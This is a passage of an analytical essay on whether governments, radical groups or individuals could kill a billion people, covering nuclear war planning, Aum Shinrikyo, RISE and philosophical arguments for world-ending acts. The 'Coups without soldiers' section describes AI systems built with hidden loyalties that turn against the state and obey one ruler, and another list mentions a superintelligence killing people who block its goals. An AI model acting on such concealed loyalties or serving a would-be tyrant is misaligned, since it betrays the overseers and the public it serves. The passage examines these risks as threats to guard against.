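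Dulić also rejected Rummel's assumption that overestimates and underestimates tend to cancel out. An estimate cannot fall below zero but has no upper limit, so overestimates can be much further off than underestimates. If the true toll were 100,000 and two sources gave 50,000 and a million, the midpoint would be more than five times the true toll. After Rummel defended his work, Dulić answered in *A Reply to Rummel* (2004) that Rummel had avoided the central issue, the quality of his sources.

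Rummel's revised total is about 262 million people, killed by many governments over a hundred years. Half of that would still be 131 million, but even the full total is only about a quarter of a gigadeath. His highest figure for a single regime is 76.7 million, for the Chinese communists, and it would take about thirteen such regimes to kill a billion people.

The Khmer Rouge killed a large share of the people they ruled. Rummel estimated that they killed more than 31 percent of Cambodians in under four years. Harff came to prefer a much lower estimate of 1.2 to 1.3 million deaths among about 7 million people, or roughly 18 percent. A regime that killed even 18 percent of the world's population today would kill about 1.5 billion people. The Khmer Rouge ruled only Cambodia and lost power because Vietnam invaded, so their small reach limited the toll more than any restraint did.

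Rummel summed up his explanation as "Power kills, absolute Power kills absolutely". Harff replied that power permits mass killing but does not cause it. She noted that Saudi Arabia is one of the world's most authoritarian states, yet its executions number only in the hundreds. The greatest death tolls came when rulers tried to remake a whole society to fit an ideology. If she is right, most dictators would not kill a billion people even if they had the means, because they would have no reason to.

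### Something left to rule

Many people expect that governments would not kill billions, because rulers want something left to rule. *Agential Risks* (Torres, 2016) argues that states are unlikely to seek human extinction, because anyone who wants every human dead must be willing to die too, while states usually fight to defend or enlarge their territory.

The argument is a sound reason to doubt that a ruler would cause human extinction, but a weak reason to doubt that one would kill a billion people. A ruler who killed a billion foreigners would still have more than seven billion people left to rule or trade with. Torres also noted that a state could plan a limited attack and miscalculate. Nobody knows how many missiles would make other governments submit without causing a nuclear winter.

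Fear of retaliation is a better reason to expect restraint, because it applies even to attacks that would fall far short of extinction. But it does not protect people whose governments cannot hit back, and it may fail if a leader thinks that war is unavoidable or that he has nothing left to lose.

Deterrence also requires governments to prepare for the killing they hope to prevent. In 1961 the White House asked the American Joint Chiefs of Staff how many people their plan for general war would kill. Daniel Ellsberg, who drafted the question, wrote in *The Doomsday Machine* (2017) that their answer came to about 600 million, or a fifth of humanity. The estimate included about 100 million people in allied western European countries who might die from fallout. It excluded deaths from Soviet weapons and from nuclear winter, which scientists had not yet described.

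The staff of an elected government had prepared an attack that might well have killed a billion people, counting deaths from the famine that would have followed. Preparing the plan was not a decision to use it, and the planners hoped that they would never have to. But no dictator was involved, and nobody had to want those deaths for their own sake.

### Mao, Castro and Hitler

In November 1957, Mao told a meeting of communist parties in Moscow that a nuclear war might kill a third of the world's 2.7 billion people, and that this figure was probably too low. In the *Excerpt from the Unedited Translation of Mao Zedong's Speech* (1957), he calls the prospect very frightening but adds that "it would not be that bad even if it were a half", or 1.35 billion people. He said imperialism would be gone, the survivors would live under socialism, and the population would recover within a century.

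Mao's remarks shocked his Soviet hosts, but he was not proposing to start a war. He said the imperialists would have to impose it, and in the same speech he asked for fifteen years of peace. China had no nuclear weapons until 1964, so he had reason to sound unafraid of them. The English version was also translated from a Russian translation, and Mao later edited the Chinese text, *Speech at a Meeting of the Representatives* (1957), so we shouldn't make too much of a single phrase.

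In January 1965 the American journalist Edgar Snow asked Mao about a similar remark, that China could lose hundreds of millions of people and still begin again. According to Snow's *Interview with Mao*, Mao did not remember saying this but might have, and he refused to deny it. He agreed that nuclear war would not be a good thing, and said that anyone who had to fight should use conventional weapons. The evidence suggests that Mao thought a gigadeath would be bearable if his cause survived, but not that he wanted one.

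Fidel Castro came close to asking for a nuclear attack during the Cuban missile crisis. On 26 October 1962, he warned the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev that American forces would almost certainly attack within three days. *Fidel Castro's Letter* calls air strikes the most likely form of attack, but says that if the Americans invaded to occupy Cuba, "that would be the moment to eliminate this danger forever". Castro argued that the Soviet Union must not let the Americans strike it first with nuclear weapons.

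Khrushchev took this as a proposal to strike first. In his reply of 30 October (in Khrushchev and Castro's *Cuban Missile Crisis*, 1962), he called the proposal wrong because it would start a thermonuclear world war in which Cuba would burn first. He wrote that communists fought imperialism "not in order to die" but to win.

Castro protested that Khrushchev had misunderstood him. He said he had meant a strike only if the enemy attacked Cuba and Soviet soldiers were dying beside Cubans, according to *Cable from Soviet Ambassador to Cuba Alekseev to USSR Foreign Ministry* (Alekseev, 1962). The ambassador answered that Moscow had probably understood this condition. When the letter became public in 1990, newspapers disagreed about what it meant. The Los Angeles Times ran the headline *Castro Urged Soviet Nuclear Attack in '62*, and the Deseret News ran *Letter Shows Castro Opposed Pre-emptive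 Strike Against U.S*.

Castro wanted the Soviet Union to respond with nuclear weapons if conventional forces invaded Cuba, though he did not ask for an unprovoked attack. At a conference in Havana in 1992, he said he would have agreed to their use even though he expected Cuba to disappear. He is therefore an example of a ruler willing to sacrifice his own country, but Khrushchev, who controlled the missiles, was not willing to sacrifice the Soviet Union.

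Adolf Hitler's last months are the best-known case of a ruler with nothing left to lose. On 19 March 1945 he ordered the destruction of all transport, communications, industry and supplies in Germany that the enemy might use. *Hitler's "Scorched Earth" Decree (Nero Decree)* (Hitler and Speer, 1945) contains the order and a letter of protest from his armaments minister, Albert Speer. Hitler gave a military reason in the order, but Speer's letter suggests a darker one. Speer recalled Hitler saying that if the war was lost, the nation was lost too, and that its people did not need to keep even the basics for a primitive existence, because the best of them were already dead.

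Historians have often accepted this account. CASSIS's *Prof. Dr. Ulrich Schlie on Hitler's "Nero Order" of 19 March 1945* (2025) summarises the historian's view that Hitler ruthlessly equated his own fate with that of the German people. But Speer is a poor witness. He added in the letter that he might have misunderstood, and *The Making of a Gentleman Nazi* describes how he used lies and half-truths to build a flattering image of himself. *Drastic measures to defend the Reich at the Oder and the Rhine* (Schwendemann, 2003) drew attention to a forgotten memorandum that Speer wrote on 18 March, the day before the order, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that he was concerned only to save civilians.

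Hitler's order failed. By the end of March, Speer had persuaded Hitler to put him in charge of carrying it out, though Hitler knew that he would probably obstruct it. The National WWII Museum's *Sealing the Third Reich's Downfall* quotes the historian Ian Kershaw, who saw this failure as the first obvious sign that Hitler was losing authority. Blowing up a country's bridges, mines and power stations takes thousands of people, many of whom have to live there afterwards. A nuclear attack takes far fewer people, and they train to launch within minutes. A desperate ruler with nuclear weapons would therefore depend on fewer people who could refuse than Hitler did.

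### Doomsday machines

Some strategists considered making retaliation so terrible that nobody would provoke it. In February 1950, weeks after President Truman announced work on the hydrogen bomb, the physicist Leo Szilard warned on American radio that someone could design such a bomb to kill everyone. Its makers would surround it with a material that became radioactive when neutrons from the explosion hit it. The usual choice is cobalt, which turns into cobalt-60 and gives off penetrating gamma rays. Half of what remains decays every 5.3 years, so the dust would have time to spread around the world, and people could not escape the radiation by sheltering for a few weeks. After fifty years, about one part in 700 would remain.

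Szilard described the weapon to warn against it. He imagined that a state losing a war might threaten to kill everyone, including its own people, unless the enemy stopped. He did not know whether Americans or Russians would carry out such a threat, but he doubted that anyone would dare to ignore it. Later that year, the chemist James Arnold checked the idea and found that the device would have to be enormous and that its dust might not spread evenly enough to kill everyone. Uneven fallout could still kill a billion people, though no state is known to have built such a device.

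In *On Thermonuclear War*, Kahn imagined taking the decision away from humans by connecting a computer to sensors across the United States and to a device able to destroy all human life. If, say, five nuclear bombs exploded on American soil, the computer would set off the device. Kahn assessed the machine as a deterrent. It would be frightening, persuasive and hard to stop, and it might be cheap. Above all, the enemy could not hope that a president would lose his nerve, because the president would have no choice.

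Kahn thought no state should build a doomsday machine, because one failure would kill too many people and nobody could intervene. Simple arithmetic supports him. Suppose an ordinary nuclear war would kill 400 million people and has a 1 percent chance of happening each year, for an average of 4 million deaths a year. If a doomsday machine cut the chance to 0.1 percent but any failure killed all 8.3 billion people alive, the average would rise to 8.3 million. The machine would have to make war more than twenty times less likely to keep average deaths from rising.

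Kahn then asked how many lives a deterrent could acceptably put at risk if three billion, the world's population at the time, was too many. He guessed that the United States and its allies would reluctantly accept the possibility of 100 to 200 million deaths. His readers could easily reject the machine, but many of them supported a policy that differed from it partly in how many lives it put at risk.

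Leaders have found the threat to kill everyone hard to use. Mao told Edgar Snow that Khrushchev had boasted of a weapon able to kill all living things, then retracted the claim many times. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built Perimeter, a system for launching missiles if an attack killed its leaders. According to David Hoffman's *The Dead Hand* (2009), Soviet planners considered making it fully automatic but left the final decision to a few officers in a bunker. Because they also kept it secret, it could not frighten the Americans. It was more likely meant to reassure Soviet leaders that they need not launch at the first warning, which might be false.

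### When striking first is safe

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom considered technologies that could give powerful states a reason to devastate civilisation. One of his examples was a technology that allows a "safe first strike", in which whoever attacks first destroys the enemy's ability to retaliate. He defined such devastation as the death of at least 15 percent of humanity, about 1.2 billion people today, or similarly severe economic damage.

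The table gives invented payoffs for one of two rival states. Higher numbers are better, and the rival faces the same choices.

| | Rival waits | Rival strikes |
|---|---|---|
| State waits | 0 | −100 |
| State strikes | −10 | −60 |

Both states do best if both wait. But a state that waits while its rival strikes loses nearly everything, while one that strikes first loses little. With these numbers, a state does better by striking if it thinks the chance of an enemy attack is above 20 percent. Its rival can work this out too, so two governments that both prefer peace could go to war, as in Jervis's security dilemma. If a government also valued being rid of its rival, so that striking first scored +5 instead of −10, it would do better by striking no matter what it expected its rival to do.

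Secure retaliation changes the result. If striking first scored −90 because the victim could still hit back, and a simultaneous exchange scored −100, waiting would be better unless an attack was certain. Missile submarines make retaliation secure because they are hard to find.

The United States had the only nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949 and did not attack the Soviet Union, although some prominent people wanted to threaten or fight a preventive war. This is only a partial test of whether a government would kill on this scale, because the American arsenal was small and the Soviet army could have overrun much of Europe in response.

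Only India and China have more than a billion people each, so a nuclear attack on any other single country could kill a billion only if fallout or famine also killed people abroad. If Xia's team is right about soot, that famine would also reach the attacker, and no strike large enough to cause it would be safe. To kill on this scale safely, the attacker would need a weapon that spared its own people. But a leader who believed the weapons laboratories' lower soot estimates might think a nuclear strike was safe.

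### Malevolent leaders

The killer might be someone who is still trying to take power. In *Annihilation from Within* (2006), Fred Iklé, a senior Pentagon official under President Reagan, worried more about a would-be ruler who wants to take over a country than about terrorists who want to punish it. In his scenario, the would-be ruler smuggles a nuclear weapon into the capital, destroys the government, hides his role in the attack, and then presents himself to a terrified public as the leader who can restore order.

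Someone who secretly bombed a city in order to seize power would have something to gain, unlike an ordinary terrorist. But the plot would require a bomb, a political movement ready to take over, and secrecy among everyone who knew. Generals, provincial governors and foreign intelligence agencies would all look for the culprit. Hitler used the 1933 fire at the German parliament to justify emergency powers, but he was already chancellor. The bomb itself would kill far fewer than a billion people. The greater danger is that someone willing to kill a city's population would then control a state's arsenal.

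*Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* (2020), by David Althaus and Tobias Baumann, defines malevolence by four traits that often occur together: psychopathy, narcissism, sadism and Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate others). It argues that Hitler, Stalin and Mao probably had high levels of these traits, and that the traits can help a person gain power. Someone who craves power, feels little fear and is willing to lie or remove rivals has advantages over more scrupulous competitors, especially in a revolution or civil war. People with these traits are more dangerous if they can control their impulses, because those who can't are more likely to end up in prison early on.

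Even a rare trait matters if nine leaders have nuclear weapons. If one person in a hundred were malevolent, and leaders were as likely to be malevolent as anyone else, there would be about a 9 percent chance that at least one of the nine was malevolent. If malevolent people rose to power more often, so that leaders were five times as likely as the general population to be malevolent, the chance would be 37 percent.

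There is only modest evidence that malevolent people are more likely to gain power and commit mass killing. Hitler, Stalin and Mao never took personality tests, and biographers who infer their traits from their crimes cannot then use those traits to explain the crimes. Karen Landay and colleagues combined many leadership studies in 2019 and found that people with psychopathic tendencies were only slightly more likely to become leaders and were slightly less effective as leaders. Those studies mostly concern ordinary organisations, where laws and colleagues limit what a ruthless person can gain, so they may understate the advantage in a violent struggle for power. Malevolence is also not necessary, since the planners who in 1961 expected to kill 600 million people did not need to be sadists.

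### Coups without soldiers

Even malevolent rulers have needed soldiers, police and officials, who can refuse, delay or change sides. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued that advanced AI could make these people unnecessary. A head of state could replace them with AI systems that obeyed one person. Developers or officials could build hidden loyalties into systems that the armed forces later adopted. Robots and software that seemed to serve the state would then turn against it. A small group with exclusive access to the best systems could also use them to plan a coup, break into military networks or design new weapons.

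Such systems could help a ruler kill on a large scale even without a coup. In March 1945, Hitler ordered the destruction of Germany's infrastructure, but the people he needed to carry out the order obstructed him. Machines that obeyed him might have blown up the bridges. Machines could also run a famine or a purge without relying on guards who might tire of killing.

A plan to kill billions would be difficult to complete. Armed forces test their equipment, and for years people will maintain it, supply its power and hold many of the weapons. Rival officials and companies would also have capable AI, unless one group gained a long lead. In *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*, Samuel Martin rated a global dictatorship built with AI as less plausible than a catastrophic war worsened by AI, though he based his ratings on initial judgement rather than rigorous evidence.

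A coup also does not give a ruler a motive to kill a billion people. A ruler with loyal machines might need fewer massacres, because surveillance could stop opposition before it grew. But he would depend less on his subjects' work, taxes and military service, which have given even cruel rulers a reason to keep most people alive. How he treated them would depend much more on his own aims and on what foreign governments could do to him.

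Davidson and colleagues proposed that developers train AI systems to refuse to help with coups, let outside experts check the systems for hidden loyalties, and give several institutions access to the most powerful ones. An AI system that reliably obeyed the law might resist a tyrant better than a frightened officer would, but it would be less help against a government that acted lawfully. The officers who prepared the American war plan of 1961, for example, were following orders from their legitimate superiors.

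## Do radical groups want to destroy humanity?

A few radical groups have wanted to kill most of humanity, but most terrorists never have. No group has come close. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that tried hardest, killed about 20 people in its two largest attacks.

### Why most terrorists need survivors

Terrorists usually want something that only living people can give them, such as independence, a change of government or obedience to religious law. Torres gives the example of the Irish Republican Army, which could not have won Northern Ireland by destroying humanity. Suicide bombers generally die to help their own side win. The Islamic State expected the last days to begin with a battle near the Syrian town of Dabiq, but it still wanted to govern the Middle East.

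A terrorist group, like a ruler, could kill a billion foreigners and still have a people to lead. But terrorists depend on sympathisers for money, recruits and places to hide, and many sympathisers would turn against a group that planned killing on this scale. A plague or a famine would also reach the people the group claimed to defend.

### Suicide and omnicide

In *Agential Risks*, Torres listed five kinds of agent that might deliberately cause an existential catastrophe:

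- a superintelligence, which might kill people because they stood between it and its goals;
- idiosyncratic actors, who have a private grievance, as many school shooters do;
- ecoterrorists, who might attack humanity to save other species;
- religious terrorists, especially those who think they are fighting the final battle of history;
- rogue states, which are unlikely to want everyone dead but might impose a permanent tyranny.

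Torres argued that an agent who sets out to cause human extinction must be willing to die and must also want everyone else to die. Some sects have met one of these conditions. Thirty-nine members of Heaven's Gate, an American sect, killed themselves in 1997 because they expected to board a spacecraft travelling behind a comet, but they attacked nobody else. Aum Shinrikyo wanted a world war but expected its own members to live through it. Torres found no notable group that had met both conditions, but warned that one could still appear.

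One possible reason is that a group has to attract members. Aum could offer its followers safety from the disaster it predicted, and Heaven's Gate offered a better life elsewhere. A group that promised only death would have much less to offer, unless its members believed that everyone they killed would go to a better place.

Torres's test is too strict for gigadeath scenarios. A group that wanted to kill nine people in ten and live among the survivors would fail the test, even though it would be trying to kill about 7.5 billion people. The two best-documented plots against humanity were of this kind.

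### Reasons to end the world

In *Existential Terrorism* (2023), Zachary Kallenborn and Gary Ackerman, who study terrorism and unconventional weapons, identified three motives that could lead several people at once to believe that humanity or civilisation should end.

The most familiar motive is the belief that a corrupt world must perish so that a better one can replace it. Many people expect the world to end, but very few try to bring this about. In a 2010 survey that Torres cites, 41 percent of Americans, which would be nearly 100 million adults, thought that Jesus would definitely or probably return by 2050. Kallenborn and Ackerman see a danger only in believers who think they must start the destruction themselves.

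A second motive is extreme environmentalism. In its manifesto, the Gaia Liberation Front called humanity an alien species and a cancer. Pentti Linkola, a Finnish fisherman and writer, said he would press a button and sacrifice himself if it meant millions of people would die. But he never attacked anyone. The Voluntary Human Extinction Movement rejects violence and hopes instead that people will stop having children.

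Ted Kaczynski, the American known as the Unabomber, killed three people with bombs between 1978 and 1995. He wanted to destroy industrial society, not the human species. But synthetic fertiliser helps feed roughly half of the world's population, so a sudden end to industry could kill billions.

The third motive, strong negative utilitarianism, comes from moral philosophy. Kallenborn and Ackerman knew of no group that had openly adopted it.

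### The benevolent world-exploder

Utilitarians judge actions by how much happiness and suffering they cause. The philosopher Karl Popper argued in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945) that reducing suffering was more urgent than increasing happiness. This view is known as negative utilitarianism, and its strong form gives happiness no weight.

In 1958 the Scottish philosopher R. N. Smart published an objection to strong negative utilitarianism. He imagined a ruler with a weapon that can kill the whole human race instantly and painlessly. Using it would prevent all future human suffering, so a strong negative utilitarian must say that the ruler has a duty to use it, however happy most people's lives would have been. Smart called this ruler the "benevolent world-exploder" and thought the act so obviously wicked that the theory must be wrong.

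Negative utilitarians and their sympathisers have answered in several ways:

- **Popper proposed a rule for governments.** He did not offer it as a complete theory of right and wrong. This defends Popper, but not the theory that Smart attacked.
- **Painless killing is still a harm.** Nearly everyone wants to go on living, and death frustrates that wish. But future generations would have frustrated wishes too, and over thousands of years these could outnumber the wishes of people alive today. The reply works only if the wishes of existing people count for more, or if killing is wrong for some further reason.
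- **No real weapon would work like Smart's.** An actual attack would cause terrible suffering and probably leave survivors. Animals would go on suffering, with no humans left to help them. The philosopher David Pearce, a negative utilitarian, wants people to use biotechnology to abolish suffering instead.
- **Ordinary utilitarianism has the same problem.** In *The World Destruction Argument*, the philosopher Simon Knutsson points out that it could require someone to kill everyone and replace them with happier beings. If so, Smart's case gives no reason to prefer ordinary utilitarianism, though it may be a reason to reject both theories.

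Pearce's reply does not answer Smart's objection, because Smart stipulated that the weapon works. It is a better argument against a real attack, since the attacker would have to choose among unreliable weapons. Even so, a fanatic who expected humanity to suffer for millions of years might think a small chance of success justified the harm a failed attempt would do. A rule against killing would be a safer restraint, but a negative utilitarian can accept one only by admitting that something besides suffering matters.

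### Attacks on life itself

On 17 May 2025 Guy Edward Bartkus, a 25-year-old Californian, set off a car bomb outside a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, killing himself and injuring four other people. In a recording that investigators linked to him, he objected to being born without his consent. A website linked to him promoted the view that all life capable of suffering should end. Prosecutors charged Daniel Park, a Washington State man who shared some of these beliefs, with supplying chemicals to Bartkus. Park died in custody before his trial.

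If the website reflected what Bartkus believed, his case was evidence, nine years after Torres's essay, that one person can meet both of Torres's conditions: wanting to die and wanting everyone else to die. He was not typical of people who think it wrong to have children. David Benatar, the best-known philosopher to defend that position, argues against creating new lives but does not call for ending existing ones.

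In 2025 the FBI began to use the term "nihilistic violent extremists" for people who commit crimes out of hatred for society and a desire to see it collapse. Many of these cases involve online networks such as 764, whose members blackmail children into hurting themselves. That May the bureau said it was investigating about 250 people with links to 764. These investigations show that indiscriminate hatred is common enough to occupy the police, but not how many of these people would kill a billion strangers. Most of the known crimes are acts of cruelty against particular victims.

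### RISE

Two Chicago college students, Allen Schwandner and Stephen Pera, founded a group called RISE in 1971. They thought humans were ruining the planet and planned to kill nearly everyone with disease. According to the journalist Koerner, Schwandner hoped to recruit eight couples who would repopulate the Earth afterward.

Seth Carus, an expert on biological weapons, reconstructed the case in 2000. Pera had worked in a hospital and managed to grow some disease-causing bacteria. But the founders had no way to spread them around the world, and they narrowed their target from all of humanity to the states around Chicago, and then to the city's water supply. The city's water treatment would probably have killed the bacteria, and doctors could treat most of the diseases.

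The plot ended in January 1972, when recruits told the authorities about it and police arrested both founders. The two men fled to Cuba while on bail, and the Cubans imprisoned them. Pera eventually returned to the United States and received a light punishment, but Schwandner died in Cuba.

RISE shows that people can plan to kill billions without having any of the abilities the plan requires. Some of the first people who heard its plan in detail went to the authorities, so such a plan may have little appeal to others.

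### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo had far more people and money. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, led a study of the cult's weapons programmes based largely on interviews with former leaders, some of them on death row. His team published the study in 2011, and this account draws mainly on the Japanese version of the 2012 revision, *オウム真理教* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012).

Aum Shinrikyo grew out of a yoga studio that Chizuo Matsumoto, a nearly blind acupuncturist, opened in Tokyo in 1984. He later took the name Shoko Asahara. At first he taught that he and his followers could prevent a coming catastrophe if he gathered 30,000 monks and nuns. By the end of 1989 he had about 4,000 members, only 390 of whom had taken vows. According to Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, Asahara had meanwhile come to believe that the catastrophe was inevitable and only his followers would survive,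 and finally that they should bring it on sooner.

The killing began on a small scale. In 1988 a follower accidentally drowned during training, and Asahara's lieutenants secretly burned the body to protect the sect's reputation. A friend of the dead man had seen what happened and wanted to leave, so the lieutenants strangled him. In November 1989 they murdered Tsutsumi Sakamoto, a lawyer who represented members' families, with his wife and their one-year-old son. Asahara taught that an enlightened person could kill a sinner for the sinner's own good, because death would prevent further sins and lead to a better rebirth.

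In February 1990 the sect ran 25 candidates for parliament in a campaign that cost around $7 million. All lost, and Asahara received 1,783 of about 500,000 votes in his district. He had told himself that defeat would be a sign from heaven to go ahead with his plans for destruction, and soon after the election he ordered his followers to obtain a biological weapon.

Aum had unusual resources for such a project. By 1995 it had about 10,000 members in Japan and tens of thousands more in Russia, and estimates of its wealth ran as high as $1.5 billion. Seiichi Endo, who ran the biological programme, had done graduate research on viruses. Masami Tsuchiya had a master's degree in chemistry, and Tomomasa Nakagawa was a doctor. The sect bought a Russian military helicopter, acquired land in Australia where it hoped to find uranium, and sent members to Serbia to search the papers of the inventor Nikola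 Tesla for designs for an earthquake machine.

The biological programme harmed nobody, as far as anyone knows. In 1990 Aum members drove trucks past American naval bases, Narita airport, the parliament and the Imperial Palace, spraying a liquid that they hoped was deadly. Asahara had told his followers to escape the coming disaster by attending a three-day seminar on the island of Ishigaki. About 1,000 people attended, and many took vows. A second campaign in 1993 used anthrax bacteria, but apparently a harmless strain used in vaccines. Neighbours of one of the group's buildings complained about the smell. Police collected samples, but nobody tested them until 1995. Asahara decided that American warnings about bioterrorism were a trick to make groups like his waste their time.

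The sect did make sarin, a nerve gas. Members released it in the city of Matsumoto in June 1994, mainly to kill judges who were hearing a case against the sect, and again on the Tokyo subway on 20 March 1995, when they expected a police raid. The two attacks killed about 20 people, according to CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), and about 6,000 went to hospital after the second. Asahara may have hoped that chaos in Tokyo would help bring on the final war, but both attacks also had an ordinary criminal purpose, which was to protect the sect from the law.

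### What stopped Aum

The biological programme failed for so many reasons that fixing one would probably not have saved it. Bleek thinks the sect never obtained a dangerous organism, and would have struggled to grow one, handle it safely and spread it. Endo had studied viruses but had little experience with bacteria, so he lacked the tacit knowledge the work required. The sarin programme did better partly because chemists could follow more familiar procedures.

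Asahara's control of the sect made these problems worse. He chose people for their devotion, gave money and authority to favourites who could not judge technical questions, and moved quickly from one project to another. His followers avoided ordering materials that police might trace and kept most of the work within a small inner circle. Danzig and colleagues point out that this kept the programme secret but cut it off from people who could have corrected its mistakes.

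In *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program*, Rosenau (2001) concluded from the program's failure that mass-casualty bioterrorism is much harder than many had supposed. Danzig's team was less reassured, because Aum kept trying after repeated accidents and failures, and a better-run group might avoid some of its errors. Nakagawa told the team that the sect could have mass-produced sarin within a few more years.

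If Aum Shinrikyo had mass-produced sarin, it could have killed thousands of people, but not a billion, because sarin does not spread from one victim to the next. The group also tried to make biological weapons, which might have killed far more people, but it failed.

After the subway attack, several public figures and scholars predicted that terrorists would cause mass casualties with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons within five or ten years. *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019) revisited these predictions about 25 years after Aum's campaign. No attack on the scale they feared has happened. That is good evidence against the most alarming predictions but not against a moderate risk. If the chance of such an attack were 9 percent a year, there would still be about a 5 percent chance of none in the 31 years since 1995.

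### Using other people's weapons

A group that cannot build a weapon able to kill billions might still contribute to a catastrophe. Kallenborn and Ackerman distinguish three routes:

- **Attack.** The group releases an engineered disease, for instance, or tricks states into nuclear war.
- **Sabotage of protection.** The group might wreck a mission to deflect an asteroid. It would need little skill, but the attack would matter only if a large asteroid were already on its way and nobody had time to launch another mission.
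- **Systemic harm.** The group causes a smaller disaster, and the world's reaction increases some other danger. After a biological attack, for example, governments might restrict the research they would need to fight the next pandemic.

They judged the likelihood of existential harm by any of these routes "extremely low", at least in the near to medium term. Ackerman said in an interview that some people would like to destroy humanity, but that he would not "lose sleep over" it at the moment (Stone, 2023, *Assessing The Risks of Existential Terrorism and AI*).

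Kallenborn and Ackerman base their verdict on reasoned judgement rather than calculation, and they call their ratings of the three routes preliminary. The verdict concerns extinction or the global collapse of civilisation, and killing a billion people would require less. The most important example is nuclear war. Terrorists with one bomb, or none, might start a war in which states did the killing, perhaps by making an attack look like the work of a rival government. Kallenborn and Ackerman think this could succeed only during a severe crisis, and that the plotters could not predict how leaders would react.

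India and Pakistan have already come close to such a war. In December 2001 gunmen attacked the Indian parliament, and the two countries kept about a million soldiers massed along their border for months. They did not go to war, but Xia estimates that a large nuclear war between them could kill more than a billion people, mostly through famine. The attackers could have set off such a war without wanting it or knowing anything about nuclear weapons. The risk from this route therefore depends more on how governments respond to attacks by people with narrower aims than on how many people hate humanity.

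### The trouble with accomplices

Kallenborn and Ackerman think that at least a few of the world's billions of people almost certainly want to exterminate humanity. They are more reassured by how hard it would be for one person to do it. A group has more skills, but its members must share a belief that very few people hold, and each new member might reveal the plan.

Suppose each member of a plot has a 5 percent chance per year of giving it away. Three people would have a 46 percent chance of keeping it secret for five years, and twelve would have a 5 percent chance. The rate is invented, and members do not act independently, since one person's doubts can encourage or silence another's. But the calculation shows why secrecy becomes much harder as a group grows.

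Aum's inner circle of about a dozen people kept its weapons programmes going for roughly five years. A group that size has an even chance of lasting that long without a member exposing the plot only if each member's chance of doing so is about 1 percent a year. Asahara kept this risk low partly through fear and shared guilt. One follower later testified that Asahara always assigned several people to a crime so that they watched one another. When Nakagawa became distressed after the Sakamoto murders, Asahara shut him in a tiny cell for a month and had recordings of his own sermons played day and night. Bleek notes that many ordinary members who worked at the weapons sites probably did not know what they were making, so a group may also get labour by deceiving people.

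These methods did not prevent every defection. Many monks and nuns who left the compounds to campaign in the 1990 election went back to their old lives. Kazuaki Okazaki, who had helped kill the Sakamoto family, fled with $1.5 million and demanded part of the money for his silence. He also sent police an anonymous map to the child's body, but they searched and did not find it.

An informer can stop a plot only if someone acts on the information. RISE ended soon after its recruits informed on it, but the Japanese police were slow to pursue Aum, a registered religion. According to Lawfare, the police had evidence of Aum's chemical weapons before the subway attack, but no Japanese law specifically banned making poison gas. Even half-hearted policing delayed Aum's work. After police arrested three of its leaders over a land purchase in 1990, the sect expected a raid and dismantled its chemical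 and biological facilities. It did not seriously resume the biological work until 1992.

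## Could one person do it?

A person acting alone has no accomplices who might betray the plan. At present, however, the only individuals with any chance of killing a billion people are the leaders of the largest nuclear powers, and even they need officers to carry out their orders. Many writers fear that technology will give private citizens similar power.

### From rare materials to knowledge

Bill Joy, then chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, wrote the best-known version of this argument. In 1998 he met Ray Kurzweil, who gave him part of a forthcoming book. Joy thought one passage, about people drifting into dependence on machines, was partly right. On the next page he learned that it was by Ted Kaczynski, who had gravely injured a friend of Joy's with a bomb.

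Joy (2000), in *Why the future doesn't need us*, argued that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics would be more dangerous than the weapons of the twentieth century. One reason was that an organism or a tiny robot might copy itself, whereas a bomb explodes only once. Nuclear weapons had also required rare materials and secret information, and biological and chemical weapons had usually required large programmes. Joy expected that knowledge alone would be enough to use the new technologies, without large facilities or rare materials, and he called the result "knowledge-enabled mass destruction".

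Joy thought of Frank Herbert's novel *The White Plague*, in which a molecular biologist goes mad after the murder of his family and releases a plague. Joy remarked that we are lucky Kaczynski was a mathematician rather than a molecular biologist. But he underestimated how much a molecular biologist would need besides knowledge. Twenty-six years later, nobody has built the self-copying machines he feared, and laboratory biology still takes skill that people acquire through practice.

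In *Our Final Hour* (2003), the astronomer Martin Rees gave accidents as much weight as attacks, writing of both "bioterror" and "bioerror". He imagined millions of people, each with a finger on the button of a doomsday machine, so that one person's madness or mistake would be enough to set it off. He and Steven Pinker later made a bet about both dangers.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, turned the idea into a joke about Moore's law, the rule that computer chips rapidly gain transistors. Futurist Speaker's *Is Moore's Law for Mad Science Inevitable?* quotes his version, in which the lowest IQ that a person needs to destroy the world falls by a point every year and a half. If this were literally true, a minimum of 160 would fall to 150 in 15 years, and the number of people above it would rise from about 260,000 to 3.6 million, assuming that IQ follows a bell curve across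 the world's population. A reader of the blog Schneier on Security (2015) objected that resourcefulness matters more than IQ. He thought he could find enough information online to design a nuclear bomb, but he could not get the materials.

In Nautilus, Torres argued that the ratio of killers to people killed is falling, and called the result "omniviolence", a term from the political scientist Daniel Deudney. The main example comes from Stuart Russell. Three people program ten million one-inch drones and send them into New York in three trucks. If a tenth of the drones find a target, three people have killed a million. At the same rate, a billion deaths would take about 3,000 trucks, far more than three people could manage.

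### The urn of inventions

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (mixed or moderately harmful). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People cannot put a ball back once they have drawn it, and Bostrom thought humanity had avoided a black one through luck rather than care.

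Bostrom showed what a black ball might look like by changing one fact about physics. Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, but a bomb turned out to need materials that are very hard to produce. Bostrom asked what would have happened if anyone could have set off a nuclear explosion by passing an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass.

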